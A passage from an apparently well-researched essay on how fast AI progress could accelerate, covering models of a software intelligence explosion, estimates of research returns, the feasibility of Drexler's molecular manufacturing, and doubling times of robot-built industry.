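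The equation also leaves out any gain in intelligence. Ord points out that it describes a "labour explosion", in which the same chips run more and more researchers of the same ability. He considers this something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on making itself smarter, but nobody has yet modelled that properly.

### How long each round takes

The equation treats feedback as continuous, as though each small improvement immediately helped produce the next. In practice, developers have to design, train and test a better system before it can help build its successor. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time, and accounting for it changes which outcomes are mathematically possible.

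Suppose every round takes six months, but efficiency rises 2-fold in the first round, then 4-fold, 16-fold and 256-fold. After two years it has risen 32,768-fold, and the doubling time has dropped from six months to about three weeks. Like Ord's intermediate kind of growth, this eventually outpaces any exponential but never becomes infinite in a finite time, because each year has only two rounds and each round's gain is finite.

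If successive rounds of self-improvement took 6, 3, 1.5 months and so on, infinitely many rounds would fit into 12 months. Even a fixed gain of one unit per round would then add up to infinity within the year. Ord proves that a true asymptote requires the lengths of the rounds to have a finite sum and the gains to have an infinite sum.

In 1985, the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff described how rounds of improvement could keep halving in length. He supposed that AI would take over the work of making chips faster and run on the chips it improved, so each doubling of speed would take half as long as the last. If the chips stayed the same, the rounds would have to get shorter through faster training and testing instead.

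Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to approach zero. An AI might rewrite its scaffold, the ordinary software that connects a model to its tools, in seconds. Improving the initial training of a large model takes months, and replacing today's most advanced chip-printing machines could take decades. The fastest improvements affect only a small part of the system, so they would probably run out if the rest stayed the same.

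He therefore finds it plausible that progress would start out exponential at a human pace, accelerate as AI shortens the rounds, settle into a much faster exponential when they can't get any shorter, and finally level off. This would still be a drastic change, since AI research that went ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, would bring a decade of progress every year.

Nobody could therefore confirm from a short run of data that growth was heading for an asymptote. Ord shows that if some measure of AI ability grew by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next, 30 percent in the one after, and so on, it would stay finite at every date, though the first few months could look like the start of a hyperbola. Generation times would be more informative, and he suggests requiring AI companies to report them.

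### Estimates of the returns

Researchers estimate the returns by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) uses a definition in which returns of 1 mean that doubling the inputs doubles efficiency, and returns of 2 mean that it quadruples efficiency. Tadepalli collected results from that paper, from Eth and Davidson, from Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho's (2024) work on computer chess, and from *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025).

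| Source | Evidence | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | None given | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Pooled estimates | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

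Most of the central estimates are above 1, but four of the six ranges include returns below 1. Eth and Davidson conclude that software has probably improved faster than an explosion would require. The table supports a weaker conclusion, that returns are close enough to the threshold for the answer to depend on which data are used.

Tadepalli's estimate of the returns depends heavily on how he measures efficiency. He puts efficiency growth at a continuous rate of 0.92 a year, or about 2.5-fold, and growth in the staff of leading AI companies at 0.86. Dividing the first by the second gives returns of 1.07. The efficiency figure is a weighted average of four estimates. Half the weight goes to an estimate based on the falling price of getting a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions. That estimate alone would give returns of about 1.4, while the lowest of the four would give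 0.1.

This lowest estimate comes from Gundlach and colleagues (2025), who retrained older kinds of AI model with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency from 2012 to 2023. About 2,700-fold of this came from changes whose benefit depends on the scale of the training run, and the remaining factor of about 2.6 came from changes whose benefit doesn't. If this is right, much of the apparent progress in software also needed the growth in computing, and developers with a fixed stock of chips might find far fewer such gains.

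The ratio's denominator, growth in staff, is also uncertain. Staff numbers at the leading companies have more than doubled each year since late 2022, but research and engineering staff across the whole sector have grown by only about 23 percent a year. Using the slower figure would raise Tadepalli's estimate of returns above 4. Companies learn from work done elsewhere, so neither figure is obviously the right one to use.

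### Experiments and retraining

A bigger problem is that most of these estimates count only people as research effort. AI researchers also run experiments, and the computing available for experiments has grown enormously. If that growth caused much of the past progress, the estimates overstate how much researchers contributed. In a software explosion, the number of automated researchers would rise while the number of chips stayed the same, so each researcher would have less and less computing to test ideas.

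Ho and Whitfill also calculated how fast research effort grows when computing counts as part of it. They assume that computing takes about two-thirds of research spending and grows 3.7-fold a year. Total research input then grows at a rate of about 1.15 a year instead of 0.86, and Tadepalli's returns would fall from 1.07 to 0.8. If the chips are fixed and only the researchers multiply, the returns would be lower still, at about 0.27, because researchers make up a third of the input under the same weights.

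Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have historically made experiments more efficient as well. If every doubling of efficiency let developers run twice as many useful experiments on the same chips, both inputs would grow together and the returns would go back up to 0.8. This is a good answer to the steep fall, but it doesn't by itself raise the returns above 1. It also assumes that small experiments are reliable guides to large systems. If a method has to be tested in a full-sized model, even a thousand small experiments may not be a substitute.

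In the best-known attempt to measure this, Whitfill and Wu (2025) got conflicting estimates of how easily AI companies can substitute research labour for computing. A value of zero means that they can't substitute at all, and values above 1 mean that plenty of one can largely make up for a shortage of the other. When they counted all research computing, they found 2.58, which would mean that automated researchers could make up for a shortage of chips. When they counted experiments at the scale of the largest models, they found −0.10, in effect zero, which would mean that automated researchers could not.

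The second objection is that each new generation of AI may have to be trained from scratch, which can take months, and adding researchers doesn't make the new model usable before its training is done. Eth and Davidson answer that better algorithms also shorten training runs, so the rounds of improvement could keep getting quicker. But if a new method makes training twice as efficient, a company can produce either an equally good model in half the time or a better model in the same time, and if it always chose the better model, its rounds would never get shorter.

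AI could make some gains between training runs by adjusting a finished model or improving its scaffold. These gains could sustain progress during a three-month run, though Ord expects them to run out if nobody changes the underlying model. The time needed for retraining is therefore a strong objection to the idea that AGI could lead to superintelligence in days, but a much weaker objection to a takeoff that lasts a year, since a year allows several rounds of retraining even at today's pace.

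### More researchers or better ones

The standard model treats the quantity and quality of researchers as interchangeable. Tadepalli objects that if this were literally true, some number of first-year computer-science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. By the same reasoning, enough copies of a mediocre AI could replace a brilliant one.

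Tadepalli replaces this with a model in which research consists of many tasks, all of which have to get done. AI can improve in capability, which is the share of the tasks it can do at all, and in efficiency, which is how much work it does on those tasks per unit of computing. Doing a task better counts as efficiency, because he assumes that quality and the amount of computing used are interchangeable within a single task.

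An explosion needs both AI's efficiency and its capability to rise fast enough, because the slower of the two sets the pace in the long run. If only efficiency improves, AI needs very little computing to finish its own tasks, but progress is limited by the tasks people still have to do. If only capability improves, the same fixed computing has to cover more and more tasks, and no new researchers join the effort.

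Nobody has a full list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates capability indirectly. The evaluation group METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. According to METR's January 2026 figures, the longest horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46 percent of this growth to software and the rest to more computing. He then estimates how research work divides between short and long tasks, using 96 tasks that METR's human testers completed. By this estimate, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the work that only people could do before.

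This gives capability returns of 3.45, well above the threshold, compared with 1.07 for efficiency. Tadepalli then ran the model 200,000 times, drawing inputs from the range of published evidence. Both conditions held in 49 percent of the runs. He doesn't present this as the probability of an explosion, and the data are too poor to support one. The more robust result is that efficiency grew more slowly than capability in 80 percent of the runs. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of runs with the slowest efficiency growth, and in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest.

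After AGI, the capability condition would mostly stop being a constraint, since few research tasks would still need people. The efficiency condition held in 56 percent of the runs, so on Tadepalli's numbers AGI would improve the odds only slightly. He cautions that his model never reaches full automation and is unsuited to studying it. The model also leaves out the computing power that experiments need, which could make an explosion harder, and any special role for AI with better research judgement than any human, which could make one easier.

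Other economists have made the same model more realistic in different ways. Tadepalli notes that *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, a 2026 working paper by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, treats AI as one sector in an economy where advances in each field help the others. Software feedback is then one of several loops, and even if it is too weak on its own, it might still add to a wider acceleration. That acceleration would be slower than the one Yudkowsky describes, because it would have to wait for changes in chips and industry.

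### How much AI research AI already does

By 2026, AI companies had begun to measure how much AI contributes to its own development. Marina Favaro and Phillie Wright of Anthropic (2026) divided the company's model research into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time it took, and rated how far AI had automated it. Anthropic reported in September that its model Claude, under human supervision, led less than 1 percent of this work in February and 26 percent in August. The company used its own models to make the ratings. As Tadepalli notes, it published only the overall shares, so outsiders can't check the rating of any task.

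A jump from 1 to 26 percent in six months could have a small effect on the pace of research. In Tadepalli's model, research can speed up only so much while people still have to do some of the tasks. Suppose AI did 26 percent of the work instantly and at no cost. If extra work on one task could never make up for a shortage on another, research capacity would rise by a factor of 1.35 at most. Under Tadepalli's preferred assumption about how much it could make up for one, the limit would be about 2.2. At 90 percent automation, the two limits would be 10 and about 370.

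Both sides should therefore expect a modest speed-up in 2026. Sceptics can't treat it as strong evidence that returns are poor, because most of the possible gain comes from automating the last part of the work. The rapid rise in Anthropic's figure also doesn't show that the last part will go as quickly as the first. Companies probably automate the easiest tasks first, and an AI that can lead a task under supervision may still need the supervisor.

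METR's time horizons have a related weakness. Ord points out that they measure something close to reliability on routine professional computer work. An infinite horizon would mean that an AI could do such tasks perfectly at any length. The AI might still lack creativity or the ability to learn from few examples, and its rounds of improvement might be no shorter than before.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, also separate capability from efficiency. By Tadepalli's account, they focus on directly measuring how strongly research output responds to better AI, whereas he builds the answer up from individual tasks. The direct method needs fewer assumptions, but historical data are less useful for it. Whether it can give a clear answer depends on how much AI companies will publish about their current research.

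### How far software could go

Even an explosion with high returns would end when the possible improvements ran out. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill estimate in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) that software could improve by about 13 orders of magnitude, or ten-trillion-fold, which is equivalent to multiplying the world's AI chips by the same factor.

Davidson and colleagues estimate that the human brain performs about 10^24 arithmetic operations over a lifetime of learning. In early 2025, they guessed that training GPT-6 would take 10^29. If the two kinds of operation are equally useful, AI could gain five orders of magnitude in efficiency just by matching human learning. AI could probably surpass the brain's efficiency, because people spend little of their lives in focused study and evolution had to build brains from living cells. They add another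 4 to 12 orders of magnitude for such reasons, for a total of 9 to 17.

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* is a rough research note, by its authors' own description. Its estimate for improvements beyond the brain rests largely on interviews in which people guessed the size of the gains. In an online discussion of the paper, one of its authors called such limits "especially speculative" and agreed that the paper should have used a much wider range. That would make very large explosions more likely, and presumably very small ones too.

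A distant limit also has little effect on the early pace. In the first column of the table above, efficiency rises a thousandfold in 45 months whether the ceiling is 9 orders of magnitude away or 17. A transition within months depends more on whether progress stalls much sooner. According to 80,000 Hours, Davidson estimated in March 2025 that an explosion would most likely fit three years of AI progress into one, and might fit as many as ten. With three years' progress in one, a company that could run 10 million digital workers at the start of the year could run about 270 million by the end, and they would also be more capable.

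Ord lists several lower ceilings that could stop an explosion early, such as the limits of neural networks or of the available training data. Much recent progress has come from training on problems where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. Where a computer can't check the answer, performance might level off no matter how much computing power an AI had. An AI could then become many orders of magnitude more efficient and still be worse than people at some kinds of work, especially work where ideas can only be tested in the physical world.

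## Can molecular manufacturing be built, and how much laboratory work would it take?

An AI could design a whole molecular factory on a computer, but someone would still have to make the parts and test whether they worked. A forecast of months leaves time for very few rounds of making and testing.

### How the factory would work

Drexler gave his most detailed proposal in *Nanosystems* (1992), a technical book based on his MIT doctoral thesis, *Molecular machinery and manufacturing with applications to computation* (1991). In ordinary chemistry, molecules drift through a liquid and react when they happen to collide in the right way. Drexler's machines would hold a reactive molecule and press it against a chosen spot on the workpiece, with a precision of about 0.1 nanometres, less than the distance between two bonded carbon atoms. Chemists call this mechanosynthesis. The products would mostly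 be diamondoid, meaning stiff solids with strong bonds like those in diamond.

Molecular manufacturing would use two kinds of device, robot arms and mills. A robot arm could make a wide range of parts because it would pick up a fresh molecular tool for each reaction. A mill would use moving belts to bring molecules together at fixed stations, each performing only one reaction. Mills would be faster and waste less energy, but making a new kind of part might require a new mill. In Drexler's example factory, mills make blocks about a thousandth of a millimetre across, and arms assemble them.

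A single fabricator would be too slow to make anything large. Phoenix (2003), in *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory*, points out that at a million atoms a second, it would need more than a billion years to build one gram. Making a kilogram of carbon parts in an hour would take about 14 million billion devices working at that pace at once. The arm in Drexler's design has about four million atoms, according to Rintamaki (2024), in *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems*, so that many arms would together weigh only about a gram.

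Machines this small could work quickly because their parts travel such short distances. A part a millionth of the size, moving at the same speed, completes its stroke a million times as often. For the same reason, smaller modules can keep larger ones supplied. In an example from *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, one module assembles a metre-sized product from eight half-size pieces. Four half-size modules, running twice as fast, make those eight pieces in the same time. In that time, sixteen quarter-size modules, running four times as fast, make the 64 smaller pieces needed for those eight. Phoenix starts with blocks 200 nanometres wide and joins eight at a time into a block twice as wide. After eighteen rounds, the block is about five centimetres across.

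### How long it would take to make its own mass

The example factory weighs about a kilogram and makes about a kilogram of product an hour. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* notes that it could therefore copy itself in about an hour if it could make all its own parts. Drexler's general claim in *Nanosystems* is slightly more cautious, that production systems could double in less than 10,000 seconds, or about 2 hours 47 minutes. *Economic Impact of the Personal Nanofactory* (Freitas 2006) assumes a ten-kilogram household machine that also makes a kilogram an hour, so it would need ten hours to make its own mass. A thousandfold increase would take ten hours at Drexler's fastest rate and about four days at Freitas's, a difference that hardly matters for a forecast of months.

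Whether a factory could make all its own parts matters much more. Phoenix found that Drexler had estimated the factory's volume, mass and copying time, but had not described the assembly operations, the robots to perform them or the controls. Nobody had counted how many mill stations a complete set would need. Phoenix filled in many of these details with a simpler design, which uses no mills and has each computer control thousands of identical fabricators. But he had to assume that a working fabricator already existed, and nobody had a complete design for one.

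The factory would get its energy from its raw material. *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, Freitas's 1999 book on medical nanorobots, gives Drexler's figures for making diamondoid from hydrocarbons and oxygen. The reaction is a controlled form of burning that releases about 15 megajoules of usable energy per kilogram of product. The machinery turns about 3 megajoules of this into heat, leaving 12. A factory making a kilogram an hour would therefore produce 0.8 kilowatts of waste heat and 3.3 kilowatts of surplus power. One desktop factory could easily handle this, but heat and energy would limit how far such factories could multiply.

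Heat also makes atoms jitter, which could push a molecule into the wrong place. Drexler wrote on the news site Nanowerk (2013) that the energy barrier against an unwanted change typically has to exceed 50 times *kT*, the natural unit of thermal energy at a given temperature. A part that gets ten trillion chances a second to jump the barrier would slip about once in 16 years at 50 *kT*. At 25 *kT*, it would slip more than a hundred times a second, so a machine that is only somewhat too flexible would be useless.

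Small machines could tolerate a higher error rate than large ones. The simplest assembler in *Nanosystems* has about 20 million atoms and could work with one error in 100 million operations, according to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*. If each operation added one atom, about four copies in five would be perfect. Drexler expected mature systems to make one error in a million billion operations. Even at that rate, a kilogram of diamond would contain about 50 billion errors, so large products would need designs that still worked with some atoms out of place.

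### The exchange between Drexler and Smalley

Richard Smalley, a chemist who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering football-shaped carbon molecules, attacked Drexler's ideas in *Scientific American* in September 2001. Drexler replied, and in 2003 he wrote two open letters. The two men then debated in *Chemical & Engineering News*. Rintamaki summarises Smalley's original argument as "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers".

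Smalley's fat-fingers objection was that a machine would have to control ten or so atoms around the site of a reaction, and that there isn't room for that many manipulators. Drexler answered that about three atoms at the tip of a tool would be enough. Smalley was right about a machine that grips every atom separately, but the tools in *Nanosystems* hold a reactive molecule by one end, and the surrounding solid holds the atoms of the workpiece in place.

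Smalley's other complaint was that an atom would stick to the manipulator. Drexler pointed to experiments in which researchers had already placed single atoms. These show that sticking isn't inevitable, but it remains a practical problem for each new reaction. A tool has to hold its cargo firmly enough to carry it, but less firmly than the workpiece does. A self-copying factory would need a set of tools that met this condition for every part, and a way to reload them.

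Smalley also wrote as though Drexler had proposed a machine that could build anything. Drexler had used "universal assembler" as a section heading in *Engines of Creation*, though the book also said that assemblers couldn't build everything that could exist. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler, January 23, 2015*, he said that atomically precise manufacturing doesn't include such a machine. Smalley's objection applies to the popular idea of a universal assembler, but only weakly to a factory that makes a limited range of hard materials.

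In the 2003 debate, Smalley accepted that enzymes and ribosomes do precise chemistry, but he pointed out that they work in water, where living things can't make steel or silicon crystals. Drexler replied that his factories would contain no enzymes, only computer-controlled conveyors and positioning devices. This is a good answer for the finished factory but less helpful for the steps leading to it, because Drexler expects the earliest machines to consist of biological molecules in water. At some point, these machines would have to build others that work without water.

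Rintamaki thinks Drexler won the debate, but he is hardly neutral, since he was seeking money and equipment for his own mechanosynthesis experiments. Nobody Open Philanthropy interviewed for its review of the field suggested that the debate had settled whether the technology was feasible.

### What the reviews concluded

The most authoritative assessment of Drexler's proposal takes up four pages of a 2006 review of nanotechnology, which a committee of the US National Research Council wrote at the request of Congress. According to Open Philanthropy, the committee identified no specific flaw in Drexler's calculations. But it concluded that the attainable speed, error rate and efficiency of such systems "cannot be reliably predicted at this time", and it recommended funding experiments to connect the abstract designs with laboratory results. Drexler has called the recommendations favourable.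 They did support more research, but the committee did not endorse the idea that a factory could copy itself in an hour.

Britain's Royal Society was more dismissive and reported that it had seen no evidence for such machines in the peer-reviewed literature. Its discussion was only two pages long and relied mainly on the dispute with Smalley and another chemist's opinion. Open Philanthropy thought the discussion dealt with Drexler's older idea of free-moving assemblers and might not apply to factories.

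Open Philanthropy interviewed Drexler, Phoenix and three other scientists: Richard Jones, the physicist Philip Moriarty and the neurotechnologist Adam Marblestone. They generally thought some form of atomically precise manufacturing was possible in principle. Moriarty expected it to work only with a limited range of materials, and Jones doubted that soft biological machines could ever build hard ones. Drexler and Phoenix thought a well-funded effort might succeed within a decade, while the other three expected it to take longer. None of these estimates assumed millions of artificial chemists, so they are a poor guide to how long the work would take after AGI. Jones's doubt is more relevant to that period, because any designer would have to get past the step he questions.

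### What laboratories can place today

Three existing methods control matter at or near the scale Drexler proposes. The table compares them with his design. Its figures for the ribosome and for DNA origami are rough textbook values. In DNA origami, hundreds of short DNA strands fold a long one into a chosen shape.

| Method | What it places | Speed | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ribosome | Amino acids, in a chain | About 20 a second | About 1 in 1,000 to 10,000 |
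| DNA origami | Short strands, to within a few nanometres | Hours, for billions of copies at once | Some strands often missing |
| Scanning probe | Single atoms, on a surface | Seconds to minutes each | Frequent, with checks after each move |
| Arm in *Nanosystems* (on paper) | A few atoms at a time | About a million operations a second | 1 in 10^15 when mature |

Researchers now design proteins on computers, and ribosomes build them. The amino-acid chain folds by itself, and if the design is good, most atoms end up very close to their intended positions. DNA origami can make larger frameworks and hold other molecules at chosen points. Both methods make enormous numbers of copies cheaply. But the products are soft and bend too much in warm water to guide a small reactive molecule to a particular bond. Neither method has yet produced a machine that can build a wide range of other machines.

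A scanning probe microscope moves a very sharp needle over a surface and can push or lift individual atoms. In 1990, IBM researchers used one to spell out the company's name with 35 xenon atoms on nickel, at four degrees above absolute zero. The xenon atoms only rested on the metal, so the researchers positioned them without forming strong chemical bonds. A more relevant result came in 2003, when a Japanese team used mechanical contact to pull single silicon atoms out of a surface and put others back, at 78 degrees above absolute zero. Rintamaki considers this one of the most important experiments in the field because it showed that mechanical force could make and break the kind of bond that Drexler's machines need.

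Progress after that was slow. In 2008, Freitas and Merkle published a theoretical set of tools for building diamond. As of early 2024, Rintamaki knew of no published experiment that had directly followed it up. He lists five milestones: mechanosynthesis of any kind, a three-dimensional structure, a motor, an assembler, and an object large enough to see. Researchers had clearly reached only the first. Chemists have made molecular motors by other methods, but these perform far worse than the ones described in *Nanosystems*.

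Scanning probes are slow. At an assumed pace of one atom a minute, an assembler of 20 million atoms would take 38 years to build. A thousand probes could place the same number of atoms in two weeks, but someone would then have to join a thousand fragile pieces. Physics Today's *top down nanomanufacturing* describes a rule called Tennant's law, under which output is roughly proportional to the fifth power of the size of the smallest detail, so making details ten times finer cuts output about 100,000-fold. The rule describes existing tools and could have exceptions. Today's probes are slow partly because large actuators move them. An arm the size of a virus would avoid this problem, but nobody can build one yet.

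The slow progress is weaker evidence against Drexler than it first appears, because very few people have tried. The Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, one of the few organisations devoted to the goal, had revenue of $2,194 in 2013, according to Open Philanthropy. The US government's nanotechnology programme had a budget of more than $1.5 billion for 2015, but no focused effort on atomically precise manufacturing. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* records that, in the debate with Smalley, Drexler blamed the slow progress on the "dangerous illusion" that the goal is infeasible. He also said uncoordinated science projects couldn't reach it, because the parts have to work together.

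Jones told Open Philanthropy that the main cause was the difficulty of the science itself. What AGI could do depends heavily on which of them is right. If Drexler is right that the field has lacked money, agreement and systems engineers, a company with a million artificial researchers could supply all three almost at once. Those researchers would run into the same obstacles as their human predecessors, though sooner, if Jones is right.

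### The route through proteins

Drexler has always expected molecular manufacturing to start with proteins. In 1981, he wrote that the ability to design them would open a path to molecular machines that could position reactive groups. Protein design proved very difficult, which blocked this path for about forty years. In *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, Drexler (2024) argues that AI has removed the obstacle. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of natural proteins, and newer programs generate amino-acid sequences for shapes that a designer specifies.

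He described the next steps in his 2015 conversation with Open Philanthropy. Biological molecules would first assemble themselves into something like a 3D printer that works in liquid. Tiny light-controlled stepper motors would move its head along three axes in steps of about a nanometre. The head would remove a protective chemical group from a chosen site, and a building block from the liquid would then drift in and bind there. The machine could stay simple because random motion would deliver the building blocks, so the head wouldn't have to carry them.

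The printer could not place small reactive molecules, because its parts would shake too much. It would have to build stiffer devices, which would build stiffer ones still. Machinery would gradually take over from the liquid, controlling first where a molecule goes and later which way it faces. The final factories would operate without liquid and work with hard materials. Drexler advises using liquid for as long as possible, since replacing it adds a lot of complexity. According to the notes, he hadn't written extensively about how the change would happen. Jones doubts the step from liquid to dry operation.

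Better protein design therefore helps most at the start. In his 2024 article, Drexler wrote that a long chain of developments remains, including several more generations of materials and devices. He predicted that design will again be the bottleneck and that AI will set the pace. This seems to conflict with what he told Open Philanthropy in 2015, which was that soft systems are hard to design and fairly easy to make, while hard systems are easy to design but impossible to make with the tools then available. If he was right then, AI has solved much of the design problem for the early stages, and the remaining problem for the later stages is fabrication, because designers must wait for the tools to be built.

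### Can calculation replace experiment?

A superhuman designer could skip many experiments if calculation gave reliable answers. The laws that govern ordinary chemistry have been known for about a century, but solving the equations exactly for more than a few atoms would take an impossible amount of computation, so chemists use approximations. A standard simulation of moving molecules advances in steps of about a millionth of a billionth of a second. Simulating a single operation by an arm that performs a million a second therefore takes a billion steps, which requires a lot of computation but is possible for a small machine. Drexler says such simulations can easily model the machinery his factories need.

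He is probably right about gears and bearings, which keep the same bonds throughout. Reactions are harder to simulate. Most fast simulations treat bonds as permanent, so chemists need quantum calculations to predict whether a bond will form in the right place. The faster quantum methods often misjudge an energy barrier by several *kT*. Because reaction rates depend exponentially on the barrier, an error of 8 *kT* changes the predicted rate about 3,000-fold. A tool predicted to fail once in 100 million operations could then fail about once in 34,000.

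Designers can allow a margin for error. If a machine works with a barrier of 50 *kT*, they can aim for 70 *kT*, and an error of 8 *kT* would then do no harm. This is the best reason to think that stiff machinery would need fewer tests than a new drug. A drug has to work inside a cell that nobody fully understands, whereas a factory's designer can choose simple parts and reject any reaction that looks doubtful. Phoenix similarly avoided, for the most part, designs that needed individual chemical work on every part.

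A margin for error is harder to get with proteins, because a small difference in energy can decide whether a chain folds properly. AlphaFold got around this without solving the underlying physics by learning from a public archive of well over 100,000 structures, which experimenters had built up over half a century. No comparable archive exists for molecules that machines press together in a vacuum. An AI could produce some of the missing data with very accurate calculations on small groups of atoms, then train a faster model on the results. It would still need experiments to find effects the calculations had omitted, such as stray molecules on a surface or a probe tip that had changed shape.

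Simulation would therefore probably prevent most of the failures that a designer can foresee. The number of rounds of laboratory work would depend on the remaining failures, and nobody has a good estimate of that number. Phoenix could calculate a minimum time for building larger and larger factories from the first fabricator, but said that the real time couldn't be estimated with any certainty because it would include debugging and redesign.

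### Counting the rounds

In a design-build-test cycle, someone designs a thing, makes it and measures whether it works. The table is illustrative, and none of its inputs comes from a real project. It assumes each cycle has to finish before the next can start.

| Successive rounds | Two weeks each | Three days each |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 7.7 years | 1.6 years |
| 20 | 40 weeks | 60 days |

A project that takes most of a decade shrinks to two months only if it needs fewer rounds of laboratory work and each round takes less time. Superhuman intelligence mainly reduces the number of rounds, while automation and better instruments mainly shorten each one.

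Twenty rounds would be very few. Spread evenly over Rintamaki's five milestones, they allow four attempts at each. A project that started with proteins would have fewer, because it would need some rounds for the step from soft machines to hard ones, which no one has tried. Researchers would also have to learn enough from each failure to correct the next attempt. That could happen if calculations were almost always correct, but the record in chemistry gives little reason to count on it.

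Running experiments in parallel would help where designers are choosing among alternatives. If 150 of the 200 rounds compare versions of a part, and a laboratory can test ten versions at once, those 150 rounds shrink to 15, leaving 65 in all. The project then takes two and a half years at two weeks a round, or about six and a half months at three days a round. More laboratories would reduce the 15 further but not the other 50, because each of those experiments depends on the result of the one before.

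Automated laboratories could run all night and remove the delays between one person's work and the next. Much of a two-week round is spent waiting for deliveries, machine time or somebody's attention, so cutting it to three days seems plausible for proteins. Automation can't do much to speed up cell growth or the cleaning of a vacuum chamber, which may need a day or more of heating after someone opens it. Robots can run more chambers, but each one would still take about as long to clean.

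The tools might also improve as the project went on. In *Integrated nanosystems for directed assembly of diverse atomically precise building blocks*, a keynote for the US Department of Energy, Drexler (2015) said that positional control "can enable fast experimental cycle times". A molecular printer could make a new design on the spot, and researchers could test it almost immediately. If the first 20 rounds took two weeks each, the next 60 took three days and the last 120 took one day, the project would last 580 days. The first 20 rounds, a tenth of the total, would take nearly half of that time because the faster tools would not yet be available.

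Success would at first produce only one microscopic machine. Drexler's simplest assembler would weigh less than a billionth of a billionth of a kilogram, so its descendants would have to double in number about 61 times to reach a total mass of one kilogram. That would take two and a half days if each doubling took an hour, or two months if each took a day. Both figures assume that the larger machines would need no redesign along the way.

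## How fast could automated industry copy itself?

Molecular factories might take years of laboratory work to develop, or might never work. Robots could still build ordinary factories that make more robots, and the time this industry took to double would determine the pace of physical change. The world economy now takes more than twenty years to double. Estimates for a fully automated economy range from a few days to about two years, depending mainly on how much new technology the forecaster assumes.

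### From directed workers to self-copying factories

An industrial explosion is rapid growth in physical output caused by automated industry building more automated industry. In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar give numerical estimates for its three phases: human workers directed by AI, factories that copy themselves, and very small machines. They call their work a rough research note and warn that they are less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions.

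In the first phase, workers would wear cameras and microphones, and AI would advise them. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this would make each worker about twice as productive. Better planning would make firms about three times as productive, and former office workers would double the manual workforce. Multiplied together and rounded, these gains would bring physical output to about ten times today's level, and *The Industrial Explosion* estimates that this would take a few years.

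A factor of ten is probably too high. The factor of three comes from comparing the best firms with average ones, and some of that gap reflects location and pricing, which advice can't change. In US manufacturing data, a plant that outperforms 90 percent of its industry gets only about 50 percent more output from the same inputs than the average plant does. Making ten times as much steel would also take far more ore, electricity and furnaces, however well people worked.

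Once robots do all the physical work, growth depends on how quickly they and their factories can double. Davidson and Hadshar estimate this in two ways, first by dividing the value of an industry's buildings and equipment by the value the industry adds in a year. US manufacturing used $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment in 2022 to add $2.6 trillion of value, so it would take about two years to add as much value as its buildings and equipment are worth. If new machines immediately helped to make others, compounding would shorten the doubling time to about 17 months.

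The note mistakenly gives both sums in billions, while the official accounts of the US Bureau of Economic Analysis put them in the trillions. It also prints both doubling-time formulas upside down, but its worked examples use the right ratios, so its conclusions still hold.

The second estimate is based on how soon a humanoid robot could pay for itself. A US manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night, and as well as the best people, might do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months, but that price assumes that the factory to build it already exists. After allowing for new factories, and for cheap AI in place of human engineers and managers, Davidson and Hadshar estimate about a year, although their appendix ends with "a few years".

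Robots would then get cheaper as factories made more of them. Judging by other industries, Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double between one and five times before the robots' growth rate doubles. Smaller machines would eventually replace larger ones, because small things are quicker to build. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so Davidson and Hadshar take days or weeks as the shortest possible doubling time for robots.

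Automated industry could copy itself faster or slower than these animals do. Evolution didn't select flies only for how fast they multiply, so engineers might do better. But flies eat food that other organisms have already made. An industry that had to make everything it used, including its furnaces and power lines, could be much slower.

### Growth rates from input-output tables

*The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series of online articles from 2026, gives a much more detailed estimate. Its author, Damon Binder, trained as a physicist and works at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). He assumes that AI and robots can do all the work that people do now and, at first, that no other technology improves.

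The robots are an extra assumption, since AGI covers only cognitive work. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) argues that they would follow soon after, because an AI that could do every remote job would already be good at spatial reasoning and real-time control. People have also used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, which suggests that machines mainly lacked a capable controller. This is a good argument about what robots could do, but it is less convincing about cost, because people mostly used such arms where nobody could safely go, and a factory needs thousands that are cheap and reliable.

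An input-output table records what each industry buys from every other. The column for aluminium, for instance, gives the value of the electricity, ore and machining that go into each dollar's worth of metal. Companion tables record how much machinery and how many buildings each industry holds, and how fast they wear out. Binder uses the 2017 US tables, the most recent detailed set, and divides the economy into 398 sectors.

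Suppose an industry makes everything it needs. It has $1 million of equipment and produces $1 million of goods a year. It uses $400,000 of these goods as materials and energy and $100,000 to replace worn-out equipment. The remaining $500,000 can become new equipment, so the industry grows at a rate of 0.5 a year and doubles in about 17 months.

With many industries, the same sum has to balance for every good:

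*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*

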